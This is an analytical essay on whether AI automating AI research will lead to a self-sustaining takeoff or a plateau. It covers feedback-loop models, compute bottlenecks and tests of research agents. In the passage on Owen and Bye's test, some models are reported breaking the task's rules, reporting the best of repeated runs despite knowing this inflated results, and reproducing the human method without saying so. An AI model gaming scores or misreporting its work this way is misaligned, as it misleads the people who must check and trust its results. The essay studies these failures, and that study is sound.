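Ramez Naam, a futurist who correctly predicted the fall in solar power prices, makes the case for a plateau in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He expects AI to improve very fast compared with almost any other technology, but argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He refers to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply that 1.7 times would be enough.

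The difference is in how much AI already helps. If the threshold is 15% a point, Naam's figure implies that each point adds only 1.5% to 3%. The 16 points between the two Claude models would then have made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Naam's lower numbers are plausible because people's estimates of their own productivity are so unreliable.

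The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay and calls himself agnostic, summarizes its main arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026). Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress needs exponentially more compute and money. Naam also argues that there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

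Later evidence undercuts the last argument, which Naam made in September 2026. In November, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. According to Smith, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration there, though METR relied partly on data that outsiders can't see.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* returns to the first argument in Naam (2026). For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of this gap matters less for the feedback loop than whether it changes, because Tadepalli's formula uses only the horizon's growth rate. A benchmark that always overstated the horizon by a factor of 33 would still give the right growth rate. But Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's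 internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizons. If that continues, the estimate of the capability return is too high.

Naam's case rests mainly on diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith describes, support it with data on research spending. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. On the takeoff side, Forethought and Tadepalli also assume that ideas get harder to find, and ask whether AI increases the supply of research faster than the difficulty rises. Rising costs per unit of progress therefore count against a takeoff only if they rise faster than AI can add researchers.

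METR measured this more directly in a small experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first gains more cheaply but stopped making much progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. This is what we would expect if Naam is right. However, the agents' cost curve comes from a single run, and a better model might find improvements that this one missed.

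The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the opposing case in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. As Smith quotes him, Patel thinks AI research shares the properties that made this possible, because there too AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times.

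In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive in ordinary jobs as a result. If AI research is an exception, his argument is good evidence that AI will soon take over more of it. But the argument doesn't address diminishing returns. AI's success in mathematics shows that capability can rise fast, but it doesn't show that r exceeds 1, because finding one proof doesn't make a system better at finding the next.

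Patel could be right about the years just ahead even if r is below 1. With r at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in the total research done so far would still raise efficiency 32-fold, which is about three years of progress if efficiency triples every year. A large AI workforce might achieve that gain in much less time. Whether r exceeds 1 determines whether progress then keeps accelerating, but a government would need to prepare for the initial jump either way.

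### Why today's estimates may not hold later

Researchers usually estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. This works only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. If a takeoff begins, that steady growth ends, so the formula becomes unreliable when the estimate matters most.

The strength of the loop also changes as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But the loop can also weaken if AI speeds up only some kinds of improvement. If two training steps use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them, then by Amdahl's law the first tenfold improvement in that step nearly halves the total compute, but the second cuts what remains by only 8%. An economist who measured an elasticity above 1 early on might conclude that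 a takeoff had begun, even though the loop was about to stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

They think spurts are most likely where a computer can easily check the result, as it can when AI tries to make a model run faster. Some of these improvements have a low limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. AI may also get rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at other work. In that case, the loop would pass the threshold on every measure of efficiency without leading to superintelligence.

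Burtsev shows how a self-amplifying loop can end. In one version of his model, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of what its current methods can achieve. If AI's help per unit of progress stays the same, a reproduction number that starts at 1.5 falls to 1 when AI has covered a third of the distance to that limit. A new method could move the limit and start the process again. When the number first rises above 1, the extra growth is close to zero, so the loop may amplify itself for some time before anyone can see it in the results.

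Measurements inside one company can miss a feedback loop that runs through several. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. If each also learns enough from the other's discoveries to add 0.3, the number for the pair is 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. Ho and Whitfill found that the input data leave out this exchange of ideas.

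Past efficiency gains may also be a poor guide to future ones if compute stops growing. Many of the gains since 2012 work best in large models, so researchers may have found them partly because companies kept building larger ones. Cunningham and colleagues think a company with fixed compute might find fewer gains. They think it might also look for different ones, since companies have so far had little reason to develop methods for the compute they already have.

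In practice, compute will probably keep growing, and AI can help pay for it. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips and data for the next models. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two more loops, in which AI improves chip design and then chip production. Forethought thinks the software loop alone is more likely than not to produce accelerating progress, and that the software, chip design and chip production loops together are very likely to do so eventually. The wider loops are slower because factories take years to build. An estimate that puts the software loop below 1 would therefore count against a sudden takeoff but leave open a slower one that runs through the rest of the economy.

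## Estimating whether compute or human work sets a ceiling

A company that automates its research can add researchers by running more copies of its models. But it also needs compute to test their ideas, and it can't add chips nearly as fast. If extra researchers can't make up for scarce compute, research will hit a ceiling even when AI does all of the work. Human work can also set a ceiling, as long as some tasks require people. The plateau view predicts a human ceiling. A compute ceiling would count against a sudden takeoff, but it could exist even if AI surpassed people at every part of the research.

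### How a ceiling can stay hidden

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. With labour and experimental compute as the inputs, the constant-elasticity version is

output = (g × K^ρ + (1 − g) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour by people or AI, and g is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If compute stays fixed, output has a ceiling when σ is below 1, but not when σ is 1 or higher. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^g × L^(1−g).

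Suppose both weights are ½, and compute and labour both start at 1. If σ is 0.6, ρ is −⅔. When labour doubles and compute stays fixed, L^ρ falls to 0.63. Its average with the compute term, which is still 1, is 0.815, and raising that to the power −1.5 gives an output of 1.36. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, the average approaches ½, and output approaches a ceiling of 2.8.

| Research labour | Output at σ = 0.6 | Output at σ = 0.9 | Output at σ = 2 |
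|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.36 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.8 | 17 | 266 |
| 1 million times | 2.8 | 88 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2.8 | 512 | no limit |

Doubling labour gives nearly the same result in all three columns. A company that measured a gain of about 40%, give or take 5 points, could not tell a ceiling of 2.8 from no ceiling. The results differ more once labour has grown tenfold, when another 10% increase in labour adds 1.7% to output at σ = 0.6, 4.2% at 0.9 and 7.6% at 2. A company could in principle notice that difference, but only if its compute stayed fixed in the meantime.

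Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Doubling both inputs doubles output whatever σ is, so the ceiling rises in proportion to compute, and a ceiling of 2.8 would be 9.3 a year later. A compute bottleneck would therefore limit the growth of research output to roughly the growth rate of compute. Output would stop growing only if companies stopped adding chips.

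### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ for AI research. They consider the case where AI can fully replace human researchers and compute stays fixed. If σ is above 1, the outcome still depends on the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If σ is below 1, more AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. An explosion would then require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that a fixed team of humans could cause one too, which they find fairly implausible.

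They estimate σ from what companies buy. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages. If σ is 2, a cost-minimising company will use four times as much compute per researcher and spend twice as much on it. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much and spend about 30% less. Between 2014 and 2024 compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so how companies responded should reveal σ.

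The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from financial statements when available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu price compute at the cost of renting the chips each company probably used that year. They take estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, because one news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

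One version of their model uses the amount of compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, which means no ceiling. The other uses the number of near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the company's largest training run, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

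The answers differ because they rely on different prices, which have moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if it could replace labour. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Since companies still spent a growing share on compute, they probably couldn't replace those experiments with labour.

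Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Change to the analysis | σ with compute as input | σ with frontier experiments as input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

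They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but changing how one input is priced moves the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of 1. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 325 times the starting output, whereas 2.58 implies none. The standard error of the 0.89 estimate is about 0.1, so it is compatible with values on either side of 1.

An argument for the version with frontier experiments is that adding training compute to the equation changes σ completely, which should not happen if the amount of compute were the right input. However, the assumption about research compute undermines this argument. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data, so no observation shows what a company does with more or fewer of them. Training compute then also appears on both sides of the equation,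 which is a large part of why this version accounts for 98% of the variation. Its σ depends only on how headcount moved with prices at a given level of training compute.

The one-third ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ. A constant error would not affect σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio was constant. The later paper calls the findings inconclusive, and a reader who can't choose between the two versions has little reason to change their odds on a takeoff.

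Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling is too small a change, because with equal weights on labour and compute, a manager would have to distinguish a 36% gain from a 46% gain. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would separate the answers better, although managers have less experience with changes that large.

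### Can better experiments replace compute?

Without good data from AI companies, sceptics of a takeoff have borrowed estimates from other industries. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that this value would limit AI software progress to about 6 times its present pace if labour and compute are weighted equally. Other economic estimates give limits between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

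Forethought thinks these figures are too low for AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, a range in which very different values of σ give similar output. They also measure the effect of having more workers, while a takeoff would bring better ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be 6 times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Better researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing more promising ideas, stopping failures early and running smaller trials, which have no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

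Forethought finds a limit below 10 implausible and places σ most likely between 0.83 and 1, which puts the limit at 32 or higher. This is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers. Forethought thinks differences within that range matter little in the early stages. By the formula, though, a thousandfold increase in labour raises output 10-fold at σ = 0.83 and 32-fold at σ = 1.

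A stronger argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on such models, and twice as many AI researchers, with the same chips. Doubling both inputs doubles research output, even if σ is 0.6. This removes the ceiling regardless of how well labour replaces compute.

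But it works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. If ideas need testing near the size of the largest model, and the company uses its efficiency gains to make that model more capable, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips.

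That is good evidence against the strictest bottleneck, in which progress depends on full-sized experiments alone. It doesn't show how researchers coped. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a parameter for how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can trust a run a thousandth of the full size, they can do a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-sized run. Perhaps researchers got better at extrapolating, in which case design did replace compute. The two sides disagree about whether AI researchers could get much better at it still.

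Extrapolation fails for methods that work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Under this formula, a very capable AI researcher with fixed compute would discover methods that it could not yet use. Real algorithms are probably somewhere in between.

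Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose testing how well algorithms developed at small scale work at large scale. If most of them carry over, compute is less of a bottleneck. But testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run the decisive tests. Ho and Whitfill also point out that experiments take time and that some have to wait for the results of others, so adding researchers, however brilliant, can't speed up progress without limit.

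Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that a software explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. It defines a software explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year without more hardware. A smaller acceleration would also be dramatic, so the remaining 60–90% is not the chance that nothing unusual happens.

### Lambert's case for friction

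Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects the feedback loop to weaken for reasons beyond compute. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he accepts that AI models are becoming central to developing their successors. But he thinks a takeoff requires the loop to keep running without losing efficiency, and he expects friction to make it gradually less efficient.

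One source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents do well at improving one score, such as how accurately a model predicts text, but a leading model has to get better at many things at once. In post-training, Lambert writes, more than 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He remembers the excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about automated machine learning, in which programs searched for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

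Lambert thinks the biggest obstacle is that companies will find it nearly impossible to focus thousands of agents on one problem, so each extra agent adds less. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents. Some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Because the agents are copies of similar models, they also tend to propose similar solutions. People will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, although he considers this a smaller source of friction.

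All this draws on the "complexity brake", an idea from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that further progress becomes harder as scientists understand intelligence better. Allen's evidence included patents per person, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a poor measure of progress, since one may be worth thousands of others, and they provide no evidence about research whose workforce can grow a thousandfold. Lambert's observations from training models are more persuasive.

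The most important objection came from one of Lambert's readers on Interconnects, who asked whether the friction is permanent or only today's bottleneck. Takeoff supporters can accept everything Lambert writes about present agents, because they expect the largest speed-ups only from AI that beats the best researchers at the whole job, including directing other agents. Such an AI could think of the 400 tasks itself. If its discoveries saved more compute than its experiments used, managers would have good reason to give it more compute.

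Lambert narrowed his claim in later posts. In September 2026, in *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement), he described companies that run thousands of agents at once, fairly productively. That doesn't contradict his argument about individuals, since thousands of agents may be only a handful for each employee. In October, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he agreed that models will be superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments far easier, which would make good ideas the scarce input, but he doesn't expect it to make the models dramatically different in kind.

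Lambert set out much of this before most of the recent progress, so he did not invent it afterwards as an excuse. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, his April 2025 response to *AI 2027*, describes research as examining data and following intuition. He also predicted no obvious acceleration in AI progress. METR's November estimate for Anthropic counts against that prediction, but not against his doubts about new ideas.

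In the same post, he predicts that if he is right, companies will devote a shrinking share of their compute to research and a growing share to serving customers. If a little more research compute brought very rapid progress, he argues, serving customers would be a much lower priority. The prediction is useful because outsiders could check it if companies published the figures. But a company may also serve customers to pay for later research, and the returns to research could rise sharply once AI can do all of it. A shrinking research share would therefore be only moderate evidence against a takeoff.

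His forecast that progress will look "more linear than exponential" is harder to check because he doesn't name a scale, and the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another.

### Data as a limit

Models also need data, which more researchers or chips do not automatically supply. Lambert thinks most progress in algorithms really comes from work on data, which AI does badly. While building the Tülu 3 family of models, he and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that no agent could have reached by steadily improving a score. In replies to readers, he calls current models "quite awful" at creating data, though good at getting the most out of existing data.

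Cunningham and colleagues report published arguments on both sides. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, including better filtering of the text used in initial training. Filtering probably helps only once, because a company can't keep removing the same bad text. An earlier analysis of language models found instead that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. If that continues, data should not become a bottleneck.

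Ho and Whitfill would think a software explosion less likely if most gains turned out to come from better data. Past papers can't settle this, because new models usually differ from old ones in both data and algorithm. Researchers could train old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data, then compare the gains. Much of this work can be done on small models rather than frontier-sized ones, so it could begin well before a takeoff.

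Much of the newer data consists of practice environments, which still require human work. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that hires experts to design them. For a task such as a cross-border company buyout, an expert supplies realistic documents and spreadsheets and defines what counts as success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments. Agents now speed up parts of the process, including the interviews with experts.

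A shortage of such data would probably limit the range of AI's abilities more than it would limit AI research, because AI companies have plenty of their own data on AI research. The feedback loop could then continue, but AI would take longer to surpass people in fields such as finance.

### How much human work it takes to stop progress

If good ideas and judgement remain human, how low a ceiling they impose depends on how easily other research can replace them. Tadepalli derives the ceiling for a fixed number of human researchers who have unlimited help from AI on every task it can do:

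ceiling = (1 ÷ share of tasks only people can do)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

In this formula, σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, so it can differ from the elasticity between labour and compute. At σ = 0, the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and the formula gives the limits of Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's main calculation uses σ = 0.61.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
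|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 130,000 |

If human work sets the ceiling, the ceiling rises whenever AI learns another task, so it stops progress permanently only if AI stops learning new tasks. A compute ceiling rises only when the company gets more chips or finds experiments that need less compute.

Even a permanent human role might not limit research much. If choosing what to study is 1% of research and always remains human, output could still grow 130,000-fold at σ = 0.61 before reaching the limit. Human judgement would hold research to a manageable pace only if it were a large part of the work or nearly impossible to replace with a greater quantity of other research.

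## Testing AI on the parts of research said to be out of reach

How far human work limits AI research depends on which tasks still need people. People who expect a plateau think AI will stall on open-ended questions, choosing what to try next, and judging results that no clear score can settle. Researchers had little direct evidence about these tasks until 2026, because most AI tests use tasks whose answers a program can score.

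Researchers can check whether an agent has made a training script faster by timing it, but to check its explanation of why a training method works, they have to judge the argument. Easily checked tasks are also easier to train on, since a model can attempt them thousands of times and learn from the score. But a good score can mislead. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent agents that pass the tests of a standard coding benchmark.

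### Questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. This is a stronger test than submitting AI-written papers to conferences, as some developers have done. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that is accepted.

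One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs, rented chips for experiments and web access. The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

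The agents handled nearly all of the engineering. They repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulty. On the personality question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. On the detector question, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours on weak evidence, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which the human reviewer called "proof by example".

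This is roughly what the plateau view predicts, with AI doing the work that people can specify but failing at the judgement needed in between. It is some evidence against treating good engineering as a sign that the rest of research will soon follow. But it also counts against the version of the plateau view in which AI lacks ideas, since the authors thought the initial ideas were reasonable. It fits better with the view of two researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues, who thought that AI can produce any number of ideas but can't tell which are good.

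Takeoff supporters can point to the AI reviewers that the agents had to consult. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the projects. If AI can recognise bad research, a company could use its verdicts as a score and train models on open-ended work much as it trains them on code. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

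Two questions are a very small sample, since an agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. The agents' logs provide more evidence than the two grades, and a rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software failed in much the same ways. The Opus agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain their failures. Sol did run out of money, after just over two days.

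The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To limit the effect of those doubts, the team recorded the coauthors' forecasts beforehand (the median was a 30% chance of a paper good enough to accept) and published the reviews. It also published the agent's detailed logs for the personality question, but withheld those for the detector question because that paper was not yet public.

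### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which AI had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). A model that learns by trial and error usually finds out only whether its answer passed. With the published method, the model also sees feedback, such as the error message its program produced. It uses this feedback to re-estimate how likely each part of its original answer should have been, and training moves it towards those estimates.

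GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen that paper. Epoch AI gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and some of its improvements came from breaking the rules. Without those improvements, and at similar training times, the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

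Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores, even though it was clear from their reasoning that this would inflate the results. The inflation can be large. If scores vary at random around a method's true level, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above that level, even if the method does nothing. People therefore had to check all of the work, which uses up some of the time that AI saves.

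Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI had finished. They did better, but their training data probably included the human paper. Researchers call this contamination, and it means the test measures memory instead of invention. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so. Neither model matched the human method, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

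The first two models could not invent anything, as a plateau supporter will say. But models that knew the idea also fell short, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation. Those models had trouble making a delicate method work, and the takeoff camp can reasonably expect AI to get better at that with practice.

The result also counts against one of the takeoff side's arguments. Patel expects AI to advance in AI research as it has in mathematics, because it can check its answers in both. The agents here had a score to aim at and still failed. Each check required a training run, which is slow, expensive and partly random, so the agents got few attempts and could report a lucky result as progress.

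Fable 5's score may understate what Anthropic can do internally. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the version Epoch AI tested had the same limits, its failure is poor evidence about the version available inside Anthropic.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested a smaller piece of judgement, choosing what to do next in the middle of an investigation. It went through its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better.

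Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. These figures can't show that Claude has better judgement than people, because the test only used cases where the researcher had gone wrong. Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and their suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

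How often a model would beat a researcher overall therefore depends on how often researchers go wrong. At rates of 64% and 20%, the model would have the better suggestion 24% of the time if researchers go wrong at one moment in ten. It would be ahead more than half the time only if they went wrong at over two thirds of all moments. (The 20% covers several models, so the figure for Mythos Preview alone could be higher.)

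The improvement from 51% to 64% is about twice its standard error if the two results are independent, so it is probably real. People who expect a takeoff can cite it as a sign that judgement improves with each model, as other skills do. Anthropic makes a similar argument about "research taste", comparing it with explaining why a joke is funny, which models also failed at for a time. The result counts against the view that judgement is beyond the reach of current methods, but it is compatible with the view that AI will stall at choosing whole projects, because the test covers only decisions within a project that a person had chosen. The trend on the 127 good choices would be more informative, but Anthropic has not published it.

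Anthropic also argues that progress would speed up even if Claude never acquired good taste, because people could spend most of their time setting direction, which it estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work. Even if direction made up 9% of the work, Amdahl's law would allow research to go up to 11 times as fast, though strict bottlenecks would prevent any further speed-up.

### Deep and shallow ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun

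The case for a lasting human role is stronger if progress depends on rare, deep ideas. The NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer contest to train a small language model quickly, has a public record of where its progress came from. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) sorted the records by how deep the idea was and whether the contributor had invented it, adapted it or taken it directly from elsewhere. Lowering one setting from 30 to 15 counted as shallow, while the Muon optimizer, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, counted as a breakthrough. Companies later used Muon to train much larger models.

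Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and none of them was deep or an invention. Four cases are too few to establish that AI tinkers while people invent, as a plateau supporter might conclude. About a third of the records since January 2025 were inventions. If AI's records were as likely to be inventions as the others, the chance of finding none among four would be about 20%, or (⅔)⁴. METR also sees little difference between these four and a random selection of recent human records. One of the agents found a bug that people had missed for months.

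The takeoff side can draw more support from the human records. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, and deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that speed by only about 1.5. An AI that never had a deep idea could therefore have produced most of the speed-up, which weakens the argument that AI must learn to make breakthroughs before it can accelerate research.

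Those who expect a plateau can reasonably reply that ideas taken directly from elsewhere account for a factor of 6.7, and somebody had to come up with them first. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, so the contest came to rely more on new ideas as contributors caught up with published research. The contest times also don't measure Muon's value to other models.

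The record omits failed attempts, so nobody can tell how often the agents' ideas worked or how much their human partners guided them. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, two of the most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Many of the useful ideas may also have been in the agents' training data, which is another form of contamination.

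Running the agents directly closes some of these gaps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. They made about 10,000 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. A later Prime Intellect leaderboard lists a human record of 2,600, so people seem to have moved ahead again. From a starting point of 3,290 steps, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to that record and Sol closed 36%. Epoch AI's test had ranked Sol above Fable 5. The reversal could be chance, given so few runs to compare, but it is a reason not to treat skill at improving a known design as a measure of skill at inventing a new one.

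### Mathematics and exact checks

In 2026 AI also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the Millennium Prize problem that Patel cites. These proofs matter to the dispute because sceptics had often said that AI could only recombine what it had read. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training*, which mentions GPT-5.4 Pro's solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, argues that training on checked answers works like natural selection. A model produces many varied attempts, the check keeps the few that work, and the result can be new knowledge. Plateau supporters can no longer maintain that AI is incapable of any original work.

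But someone else had posed these problems, and mathematicians agree on what counts as a solution. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, with little effort and without chance affecting the result. The plateau view can still hold for research where people have to choose the question or where no such check exists. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol provides some support for this, because it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics before it scored only 15% on Epoch AI's test. Its ability in mathematics did not simply carry over to inventing a training method.

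The table compares the tests by what people supplied to the agents.

| Test | What people supplied | AI's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up training code (Anthropic) | Code, goal and correctness checks | 52 times as fast | 4 times as fast after 4–8 hours |
| Train a strong model with a weak supervisor (Anthropic) | Problem and scoring rule | 97% of the possible gain | 23% after about a week |
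| Invent a training method (Owen and Bye) | Area of research, baseline and score | 15% of the human gain | 100% by definition |
| Answer a paper's question (Kirgis and colleagues) | Question and review criteria | Both papers rejected | Two conference submissions |

AI did best on the tasks that people had specified most fully, but having a score to improve did not guarantee success. In the weak-supervisor project, agents proposed and ran their own experiments on an open problem in AI safety and did far better than two human researchers. The agents in Epoch AI's test also had a score to improve, but they mostly failed. The weak-supervisor result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which suggests that an agent can become very good at raising a score in a small experiment without finding a method that works elsewhere.

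Better AI also helps people on tasks with a clear score. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to different models and asked them to speed up a training script. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Such gains could speed up a good deal of AI research while leaving the open-ended parts as hard as before, so the result is compatible with both views.

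### How soon a failure can be out of date

Kirgis and colleagues supported their findings with an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models did not improve at a complex board game even after 30 attempts. By the end of the year, the best models did improve. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 improve substantially over 10 games.

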